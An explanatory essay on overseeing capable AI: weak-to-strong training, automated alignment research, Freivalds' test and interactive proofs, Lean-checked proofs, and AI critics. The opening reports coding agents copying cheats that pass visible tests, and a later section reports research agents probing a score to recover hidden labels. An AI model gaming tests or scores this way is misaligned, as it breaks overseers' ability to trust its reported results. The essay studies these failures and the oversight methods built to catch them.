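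Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which marked each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating also rose when Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of these 68 agents, 30 cheated without having seen another agent do it.

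Many agents cheated even when the record showed that an earlier cheat had been rejected. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still copied it when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 34% cheated themselves.

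Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be true. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why the label made such a difference. But the record also shows them how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass, and rejecting the cheat does not remove that information. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops them from spreading. The timing of the warning also matters. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the record already marked as accepted.

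The models' parameters never changed, so these agents were imitating what they had just read. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, close to the rate without exposure. It is not yet known whether accepted cheats have a lasting effect once they enter training data. The behaviour also differs between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

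### Learning more than the supervisor knows

Some researchers hope that a strong model will learn what its supervisors meant to teach without copying their mistakes. In Cotra's medical example, the model may already be able to tell good advice from bad. The supervisor then only has to convey a preference for good advice, and imperfect labels might be enough for that.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

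(result with weak labels − weak supervisor's result) / (result with correct labels − weak supervisor's result)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 72%, and the same model trained on correct labels scores 80%, the strong model has recovered 12 points of the 20-point gap, or 60%. A strong model that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

The strong models nearly always beat their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, the weakest supervisors produced almost no gain. Recovery was also poor, at about 10%, on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which is the task closest to training on reviewers' verdicts.

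Burns and colleagues improved results on the language tasks by rewarding the strong model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest model, recovery rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method did not work everywhere, and sometimes it made results worse.

These results depend on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. If a supervisor gets 40% of yes-or-no questions wrong at random, the strong model cannot predict which labels are wrong, so it still fits the labels best by answering correctly. But if the supervisor always approves answers with fabricated statistics, the strong model can fit the labels better by approving them too. Burns and colleagues found that strong models did better when their supervisors' errors were harder to imitate. They also found that when the strong model was much more capable than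 its supervisor, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the model began to learn the supervisor's errors. With unlimited labels and ordinary training, the strong model would in theory copy the supervisor perfectly.

Human errors may be easier to learn than a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably understand human behaviour well, which would make it easier to predict what a person would say instead of what is true. A model that does this is the human simulator in the diamond example. The models in the experiment had also learned from text by people who could do the tasks well, and no such text exists for superhuman work.

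### Better methods and the need for answers

Theoretical work since then supports part of this account. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the weak model must be accurate and well calibrated, and that the strong model should not train on the weak model's labels for too long. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that most earlier work assumed clean data, while real labels often contain systematic biases. It proposes retraining the strong model on the examples where that model is most confident. *Trust Functions* (2026) presents a method for learning which of the weak model's labels to trust. It warns that confidently wrong labels do the most damage when the new cases differ from the training cases.

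The largest reported improvement came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 look for better training methods. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat preferences. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another failed on programming. The researchers then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance.

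The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see what share of the gap they had recovered, so the correct answers guided their search even though they could not see them directly. Some exploited this by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose, which revealed the true label. Others picked random starting points that happened to score well or, on programming tasks, ran the code instead of learning from the weak teacher. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks but could recognise them because the task had known answers. They recommend testing any method the agents find on entirely new data.

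The 97% result is good evidence that a strong model can learn far more than a weak teacher's labels contain. It does not show how to find a method that achieves this when nobody has the answers. A high average also does not show which errors remain, and they could be the ones the supervisor cannot see.

### Training on easy cases

Developers can also avoid bad labels by training only on cases people can judge, in the hope that the model will apply the same standard to harder ones. The evidence that this works is mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Hase and colleagues in which models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. It also cites work by Pikus and colleagues (2025), who got the largest gains from the hardest examples and very little from easy ones. Many such studies divided questions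 only into easy and hard, so they could not show how performance changes as the difference in difficulty grows.

Standard benchmark questions may also be a poor substitute for work that people cannot judge. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) builds less convenient tests. In some, a feature unrelated to truth stands out more than truth, so a method that succeeds on ordinary benchmarks may learn the wrong feature. In others, one answer is far more common than the other in the training data. In the rest, the task is impossible, and the method should express uncertainty instead of giving a confident answer.

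### Research that nobody can grade

AI companies hope to use AI agents for much of the research on making later systems safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this plan could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

The argument concerns fuzzy tasks, which have no agreed test of success, and especially those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, researchers cannot test a powerful system by giving it a chance to cause a catastrophe. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the real system. If people often make this judgement badly, agents trained on their approval will learn to make it badly too, and the errors that remain after training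 will be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research also contains errors, but give several reasons why an agent's errors would be harder to find. Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might choose a file name that lets the model detect that it is being tested. Agents can also produce more work than people can read closely, and eventually arguments that people cannot follow. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here the error might be discovered only after a company has released a dangerous system.

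A safety assessment can also be wrong when every paper behind it is sound. Suppose that ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely if a system is safe as if it is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the results are independent, they multiply the odds of safety by 3^10, or about 59,000. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers share a false assumption, in which case the results would look just as reassuring for an unsafe system. The papers can then multiply the odds by no more than 10, and adding more papers with the same assumption cannot raise that limit. Starting from even odds, the chance that the system is unsafe is about 9%, compared with about 1 in 59,000 if the results were independent. Agents with the same parameters and training are likely to share assumptions, and reviewers may not know what those are.

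Bowkis and colleagues think that weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard training might help, but that researchers could not tell whether it had. For example, developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design a test that reveals whether a new model is honest. To check this, they would have to judge which new tests were good, which they could not do to begin with. The agents that recovered 97% of the gap had a score to aim for, but a safety assessment has none. Anthropic also concedes that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging" in its announcement of a follow-up in which Claude trained models to do better on safety benchmarks.

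The argument shows how oversight can fail, but not how likely that is. Bowkis and colleagues say that many of today's errors are still fairly easy to catch, and they don't estimate how often an error would survive careful review. Their case is weaker if reviewers' mistakes on these tasks are mostly random, or if strong models understand good research well enough to disregard those mistakes. Either possibility can be tested on a small scale. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, so the answers are known but the agents haven't seen them. They also suggest sandwiching experiments, and exercises in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them.

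## Random tests and formal proofs that a weaker checker can trust

Human reviewers tend to catch fewer faults as a system becomes more capable than they are. But for some tasks, computer scientists have devised checks with a guaranteed minimum catch rate, no matter how capable the system is. One of the simplest is a test of matrix multiplication that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

### Freivalds' test

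A matrix is a table of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications, because each of the million entries in the result is a sum of 1,000 products. Suppose a powerful computer outputs C as the product of A and B, and a much weaker one has to check the result. The weaker computer may not have time to repeat the work. Checking a random sample of C's entries won't help much either, because if only one entry is wrong, a sample of 300 will include it 0.03% of the time.

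Freivalds' test starts with a random list t of 1,000 zeros and ones, each chosen by a coin toss. The checker multiplies B by t, multiplies the result by A, and separately multiplies C by t. If C is correct, then

A(Bt) = Ct

Multiplying a matrix by a list is far less work than multiplying two matrices, so the whole test takes about three million multiplications.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the claimed C has 51 in place of 50. With t = (1, 1), A(Bt) is (41, 93) and Ct is (41, 94), so the checker rejects C. With t = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the checker misses the error. The checker catches the error only when the second number in t is 1, which happens half the time.

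The same reasoning works for any wrong product. Let D be the difference AB − C, and suppose D has a nonzero entry d in row j and column k. The number in position j of Dt is then

d × t_k + (terms that do not depend on t_k)

Changing t_k from 0 to 1 changes this number by d, so the number cannot be zero in both cases. A coin toss sets t_k, so a wrong product passes each test with probability at most 1/2. It passes 20 independent tests with probability at most (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. Twenty tests take about 60 million multiplications, 6% of the number needed to multiply the matrices.

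One test therefore catches any wrong product with probability at least 50% and never rejects a correct one. This holds no matter who produced C or how well they hid the error. The test requires exact arithmetic, and the other computer must commit to C before the coin tosses, because if it had t in advance, it could construct a wrong C that passed.

### Proofs by conversation

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions that depend partly on chance. The proof must have completeness, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and soundness, meaning that no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

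Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look the same to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the balls differ in colour, the friend can always tell. If they are identical, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the colour-blind person therefore has good evidence that the colours differ, even though they cannot see the difference.

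In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that interactive proofs can establish a wide range of claims, such as that a player can force a win in a game of limited length, even when there are far too many possible games for the verifier to examine. The prover may need enormous computing power, but the verifier does not. Debate between AI systems, a later proposal for oversight, uses two opposing provers instead of one.

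A probabilistically checkable proof requires no back-and-forth between verifier and prover. In the early 1990s, Sanjeev Arora and several other computer scientists showed that any proof a computer can check efficiently by reading it in full can be rewritten in a longer form that a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen symbols. The number of symbols read stays the same however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, while any purported proof of a false claim fails at least half the time. Repeating the check makes the chance of accepting a false claim as small as the verifier likes.

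The rewriting works because it spreads errors out. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so records of their heights at the same 1,000 points differ in at least 999 places. Similarly, two different polynomials of degree d (sums of multiples of powers of x up to x^d) agree at no more than d points. The rewritten proof records the values of such polynomials at far more points than their degree, so a single false step in the original affects almost all of the record. Further random tests check that a dishonest prover has not written down arbitrary numbers instead.

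### Why this does not work for ordinary outputs

An error in an ordinary output can be confined to one place. If one line in a 1,000-line code change opens a security hole, a reviewer who reads 20 random lines has a 2% chance of seeing it. Rewriting the code so that any difference spreads throughout the file would help only a reviewer who already had a correct version to compare it with.

Freivalds' test and probabilistically checkable proofs also need an exact claim. "C is the product of A and B" is exact, but "this change repairs the login page" doesn't specify what counts as repaired. Finally, the theorems assume that the verifier carries out every check correctly, but people make mistakes even with simple comparisons.

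### When the person checking makes mistakes

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops the assumption of a perfect verifier. In its main example, a language model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before the conversation begins, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, the check of those two sessions fails whatever the model replies.

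The organiser may ask other questions, but only checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim count as evidence. The organiser rejects the claim if a single check fails. The organiser also rejects it if the time for questions runs out before there is enough evidence to accept it, so a rejection does not mean that the claim is false.

Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and let h be the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly. In the worst case every human mistake lets a false claim through, so the chance that it passes one check is at most

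1 − h(1 − q)

The organiser multiplies these limits together, one for each passed check, and accepts the claim once the product falls to a level chosen in advance, such as 5%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a false claim never exceeds the chosen level, even if the model adapts its answers to the earlier questions. They also prove that, if there is time for enough checks, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the chance that, in every round, the model gives a usable answer and the person checks it correctly.

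The table applies both guarantees to Freivalds' test, assuming that the person does each check correctly 98% of the time and that the model always gives a usable answer.

| Checks required | Highest chance that a false claim passes | Guaranteed chance that a true claim passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 67% |

Each added check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail. A company that wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones has to use exactly five checks here, because four would accept too many false claims and six would reject too many true ones. If the model also fails to give a usable answer 1% of the time, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim after 20 checks falls from 67% to 55%.

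The protocol rejects a claim at the first failure, but repeating a failed calculation would save most of the true claims it wrongly rejects. If the second attempt is also correct 98% of the time, regardless of the first, a true claim survives 20 checks more than 99% of the time. A false claim still passes only about twice in a million. Repeating the calculation would not work if the same confusing presentation misled the person both times.

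Several small checks can be better than one large check, but only if the small checks are much easier. In one calculation, Zhang and colleagues assume that a person multiplying two matrices directly gets the right result 93.8% of the time, so up to 6.2% of false claims could pass. Five rounds of Freivalds' test reduce this to 3.3% for the same total effort, and a true claim still passes at least 91% of the time. These figures depend on how mentally demanding the researchers assumed each task to be. If direct multiplication were half as demanding, it would also meet the targets of passing at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones.

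When errors are not spread out, random checks can take more work than checking everything, as the schedule shows. Suppose it has 100 requirements, only one of which fails, and the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time. To limit the chance of accepting this schedule to 5%, the organiser needs 332 random checks, although going through the whole list would take only 100. If the organiser checks a random requirement in only a fifth of the rounds and follows up on suspicious answers in the rest, the same guarantee requires 1,663 rounds. The follow-up questions may well find the conflict sooner, but nobody can say in advance how likely that is.

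For a real review, h may be the hardest number to obtain. It has to hold for every answer the model could give, including accurate answers presented in a way that makes mistakes more likely, so an average success rate from an experiment is not enough. A more capable model might also be better at causing mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about its answer and then accepted or rejected that answer. The simulations tested whether answers that stay the same under questioning are more likely to be right. They did not test the protocol's guarantees, because the questioner used neither prescribed checks nor the rule for adding up evidence. Zhang and colleagues have not tested the protocol on people.

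The results depended on the questions and the models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku accepted 101 of Sonnet's 151 correct first answers unchanged, and 7 of its 47 wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the same pair did no better than chance, and Haiku accepted 25% of correct answers and 32% of wrong ones. A stronger pair did fairly well there, with Gemini 3.1 Pro accepting 73% of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 37% of its wrong ones.

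Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 6% of these answers, or 9% when Sonnet was also told that it was facing a smaller model. These low rates are encouraging, but the test covered only two sets of instructions, whereas the soundness guarantee covers every possible strategy.

### Formal proof

People don't have to check individual steps if the output is a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, the author writes the theorem and proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The kernel reads the whole proof and rejects it if even one step is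 invalid, so it does not matter whether errors are spread out.

Until recently, writing formal proofs took too long for most research. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and roughly 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Authors can also build on Mathlib, a shared Lean library with nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions.

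An AI system can therefore supply a proof that a much weaker program can check. Such a proof is valuable even when the system is good at mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the papers that had no Lean code.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Some zeros lie at the negative even numbers. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

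Anthropic's AI, Claude, and one of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge, found a proof together, which Alpöge made public on 20 November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, which would take more than six months to read nonstop at one line a second. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that ordinary written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Volunteers certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

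The fastest check in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. A computer can only confirm that a proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean. People had to make sure that this theorem was the Riemann hypothesis and that the computer's result could be trusted.

They first had to read the statement. With the related theorems that Alpöge also proved, it is about twenty lines long, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains those lines clause by clause. In words, the main statement is that if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

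The exception for 1 shows how a formal statement can go wrong. Zeta has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one, about −0.977. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll wrote this part of the library and described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). When Loeffler first announced the formal statement, it did not exclude 1, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. The omission was harmless because the assigned value is not zero. If it were zero, 1 would count as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal statement would be false even if the Riemann hypothesis were true.

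The statement also depends on definitions in Mathlib, so an altered copy of Mathlib in the release could have changed what the same twenty lines meant. Sutherland therefore compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official ones, byte by byte. Volunteers also wrote a separate file containing only the statement and a reference to Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Experts in number theory had already examined Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis.

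A formal proof can also contain a hidden assumption. Lean lets an author declare an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof, so someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a scan of all the source files for unproved assumptions. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Finally, the checking program might contain a mistake. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how such mistakes became a practical concern in 2026, when AI models got good at finding them. People found several bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers, and some worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked to.

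Lean's developers recommend running several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they do not share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker called con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof, as did Lean's kernel and several other checkers. Volunteers ran these checks on an exported copy that could not execute malicious code hidden in the original files.

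Rubinstein and Sutherland both used an AI agent, Claude Code, to run their checks. Nobody has to trust the agent's report, because they published instructions for repeating the checks, and dozens of other people compiled the original files and got the same result. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude. Six checkers accepted that version.

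### Proving the wrong thing

Mathematicians had spent years preparing the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but other statements get much less attention. Kevin Buzzard gives a cautionary example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The example is an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts the definition, but 0 is a natural number in Lean, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

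A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous than a false statement, because only a true statement can have a valid proof. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code that Buzzard discusses, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, which claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, the code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the Lean code had passed could easily have been misled.

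Reading the statement can be a large task. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked all the important definitions, and he considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

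A formal proof of a theorem mathematicians already accept is reasonable evidence that its definitions are correct, because a mistake in them would probably have made the statement false and therefore impossible to prove. The proof of a new theorem is weaker evidence, because a mistake might instead have turned a hard problem into an easy one.

Software has the same problem, and people agree less about what statement should be proved. Suppose a company requires a formal proof that nobody can log in without the correct password. A login page that never lets anyone in meets this requirement. The company might add that the correct password must always work, but the page could still publish every password it receives. People have to think of each requirement themselves, and a more capable system can find more ways to meet the written requirements without doing what the company wanted.

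Even when engineers have a good specification, they still have to check the program that customers use against it. The Lean project's website describes how Amazon's cloud business, AWS, does this for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Engineers write a model of the software in Lean and prove security properties of the model. They then run the model and the real software on the same inputs and compare the results. The proofs cover every possible input to the model, but the evidence that the real software matches the model comes from a sample of inputs.

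Some work has no exact specification. Zhang and colleagues exclude creative work and contested judgements from their guarantees for this reason, and the same applies to tasks such as deciding whether a safety assessment is convincing. A company might prove that a model's software cannot write files outside a particular folder, but not that the model is safe to release. Someone still has to judge which provable properties matter and whether together they are enough.

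### Truth without understanding

A computer can also confirm a result before anyone understands why it is true. The communities certified the Riemann proof on 21 November 2026. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language, with the help of several AI systems. The version of 22 November was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses, and some of their content would have to come from the Lean code.

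In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned about this gap in a declaration that Tao published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but say that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal. In the past, solving a famous problem usually produced new ideas, which mathematicians spent years discussing, simplifying and teaching. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce true-or-false answers so quickly that this work never happens.

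Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that ideas about what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, have always changed. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups filled thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician could fully absorb. It may take many people to interpret an AI's proof, but Nguyen does not think this is necessarily bad.

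Hales puts more weight on the reliability of mathematics and its support for science, and a formal proof provides both whether or not anyone understands it. An engineer who needs a theorem to be true can rely on a checked proof without reading it. But people need some understanding of a subject to notice that a formal statement is too weak or leaves out something important. If AI systems do the work that used to give mathematicians that understanding, fewer people may be able to check the statements.

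## AI critics, smaller subtasks and chains of overseers

Few outputs come with a proof that a computer can check. For the rest, researchers have proposed that AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. Most of these proposals assume that judging a piece of work is easier than producing it.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, make this assumption for many tasks but not all. One of their examples is a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. A computer may need an impractically long time to find such a trip in a large network, but it can quickly confirm a proposed one by following it. Most computer scientists believe that many problems are like this, though nobody has proved it. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, adds that spectators can tell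 who is winning a match they could never play in, and customers can choose between phones they could never build.

The assumption that an answer is easier to check than to produce fails for yes-or-no questions. Someone who cannot work out whether two drugs are safe together cannot judge the answer "yes" either. Leike and Krueger's team argue that asking for an explanation solves this, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to write. That may be too hopeful, since the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after reading its reasons for them. Cryptography provides another exception, because encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. Signing your name is also easier than deciding whether a scribble is your signature.

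It can also be easy to confirm a reported fault even when it is hard to confirm that there are no faults. If someone reports that a program crashes on an empty file, a programmer can check by running it on one. Confirming that the program never crashes may take longer than writing it did. An AI assistant can therefore spare people the search for faults, but only for the ones it finds.

### AI critics

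A critic is a model that reads a question and an answer and lists the answer's faults. A person then decides which of the reported faults are real.

Suppose a critic reports a real fault in 80% of faulty outputs and an imaginary one in 30% of sound outputs. The person confirms 90% of the real faults and mistakenly accepts 20% of the imaginary ones. If the person relies entirely on the critic's reports, the pair has a catch rate of 72% and a false alarm rate of 6%, even if the person could not have found any of the faults alone. But if the reports are so technical that the person cannot tell real faults from imaginary ones and accepts 60% of both, the catch rate falls to 48% and the false alarm rate rises to 18%.

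In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested whether a model's critiques helped people find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries came from a model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who had planted a subtle flaw. Raters looked for as many faults as they could, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques, so even with help they missed more than half. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the aided ones, which suggests the raters were not simply accepting more false criticisms.

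Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could detect flaws in an answer with how well it could explain them. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the researchers found no clear sign that the gap between detection and explanation was narrowing. A model's critique may therefore omit information the model has about a flaw.

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that reviewed code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it.

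CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. For bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. When contractors edited its critiques instead of starting from scratch, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

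The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters working without a critique lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and the contractors had read its critique.

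McAleese and colleagues list several limits. The programs were short, and the inserted bugs differ from the ones models make. The researchers also did not train a new model on the improved ratings to see whether it wrote better code. They warn that a critic could make training worse by giving all the raters the same bias.

### A code reviewer in daily use

By late 2025 OpenAI had turned this research into a working code reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a model that can search a project's whole codebase and run programs, whereas most earlier reviewers saw little beyond the proposed edits. It reviewed every pull request inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day.

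Developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so the team deliberately accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in return for more reliable comments. A comment is worth making if the expected saving exceeds the expected cost. Let p be the chance that the comment is correct, S the saving if it is, V the cost of checking it, and F the further cost of a false alarm. The reviewer should comment when

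pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0

which is the same as

p > (V + F)/(S + F)

If a bug would take 100 minutes to repair later, a check takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20, the reviewer should report the bug only if it is at least 25% sure the bug is real. For a bug that would take 10,000 minutes to repair, the threshold falls to 0.3%. The reviewer should therefore report even a faint suspicion of a disastrous bug, provided it can tell how disastrous the bug would be.

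OpenAI measures the reviewer's success mainly by how developers respond to its comments. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments, and more than 80% of their reactions were positive. Both figures leave out the faults the reviewer missed, so neither measures its catch rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty. A cautious reviewer flags 10 changes and is right about 8, so developers approve of 80% of its comments, but it catches only 8% of the faults. A more thorough reviewer flags 120 and is right about 72, so developers approve of only 60% of its comments, but it catches 72% of the faults.

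Developers can also misjudge comments. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) says that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. Several times Trębacz thought a comment on her own code was mistaken, and found only after an hour's work that it was right. A developer with less time would have dismissed such a comment.

Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on known faults, and it found a large share of the serious ones using much less computation than it took to write the code. But an earlier AI reviewer had reported those faults and people had confirmed them, so the test could not include any that both had missed. Anthropic's test of its own reviewer on past incidents at least used faults discovered through the damage they caused.

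OpenAI also reports that fewer merged changes now need later repair, but this covers only faults that somebody has noticed. Trębacz says some people have begun to treat the reviewer's approval as proof that code is safe.

### Splitting a task into smaller pieces

An AI critic helps little if the person cannot understand its criticisms. Another approach is to split a task into pieces simple enough for a person to judge.

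*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version of the subtask approach called iterated amplification. Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a transit system. A person divides the question into smaller ones about usefulness, cost and risk, and gives each to a copy of an AI model. The person then combines the answers, deciding for instance how much money a shorter wait is worth. The developers train the model to produce the combined answer directly. Copies of the improved model can handle harder subquestions, so the person can use them to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

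Christiano and colleagues tested this on five artificial tasks. In one, the model received a rule that moves each of 64 numbers to a new position and had to work out where a number ends up after many moves. One can find a number's position after eight moves by finding its position after four and then repeating the question from there. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. However, a fixed program split the questions, using a suitable method already built into it for each task. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real problems.

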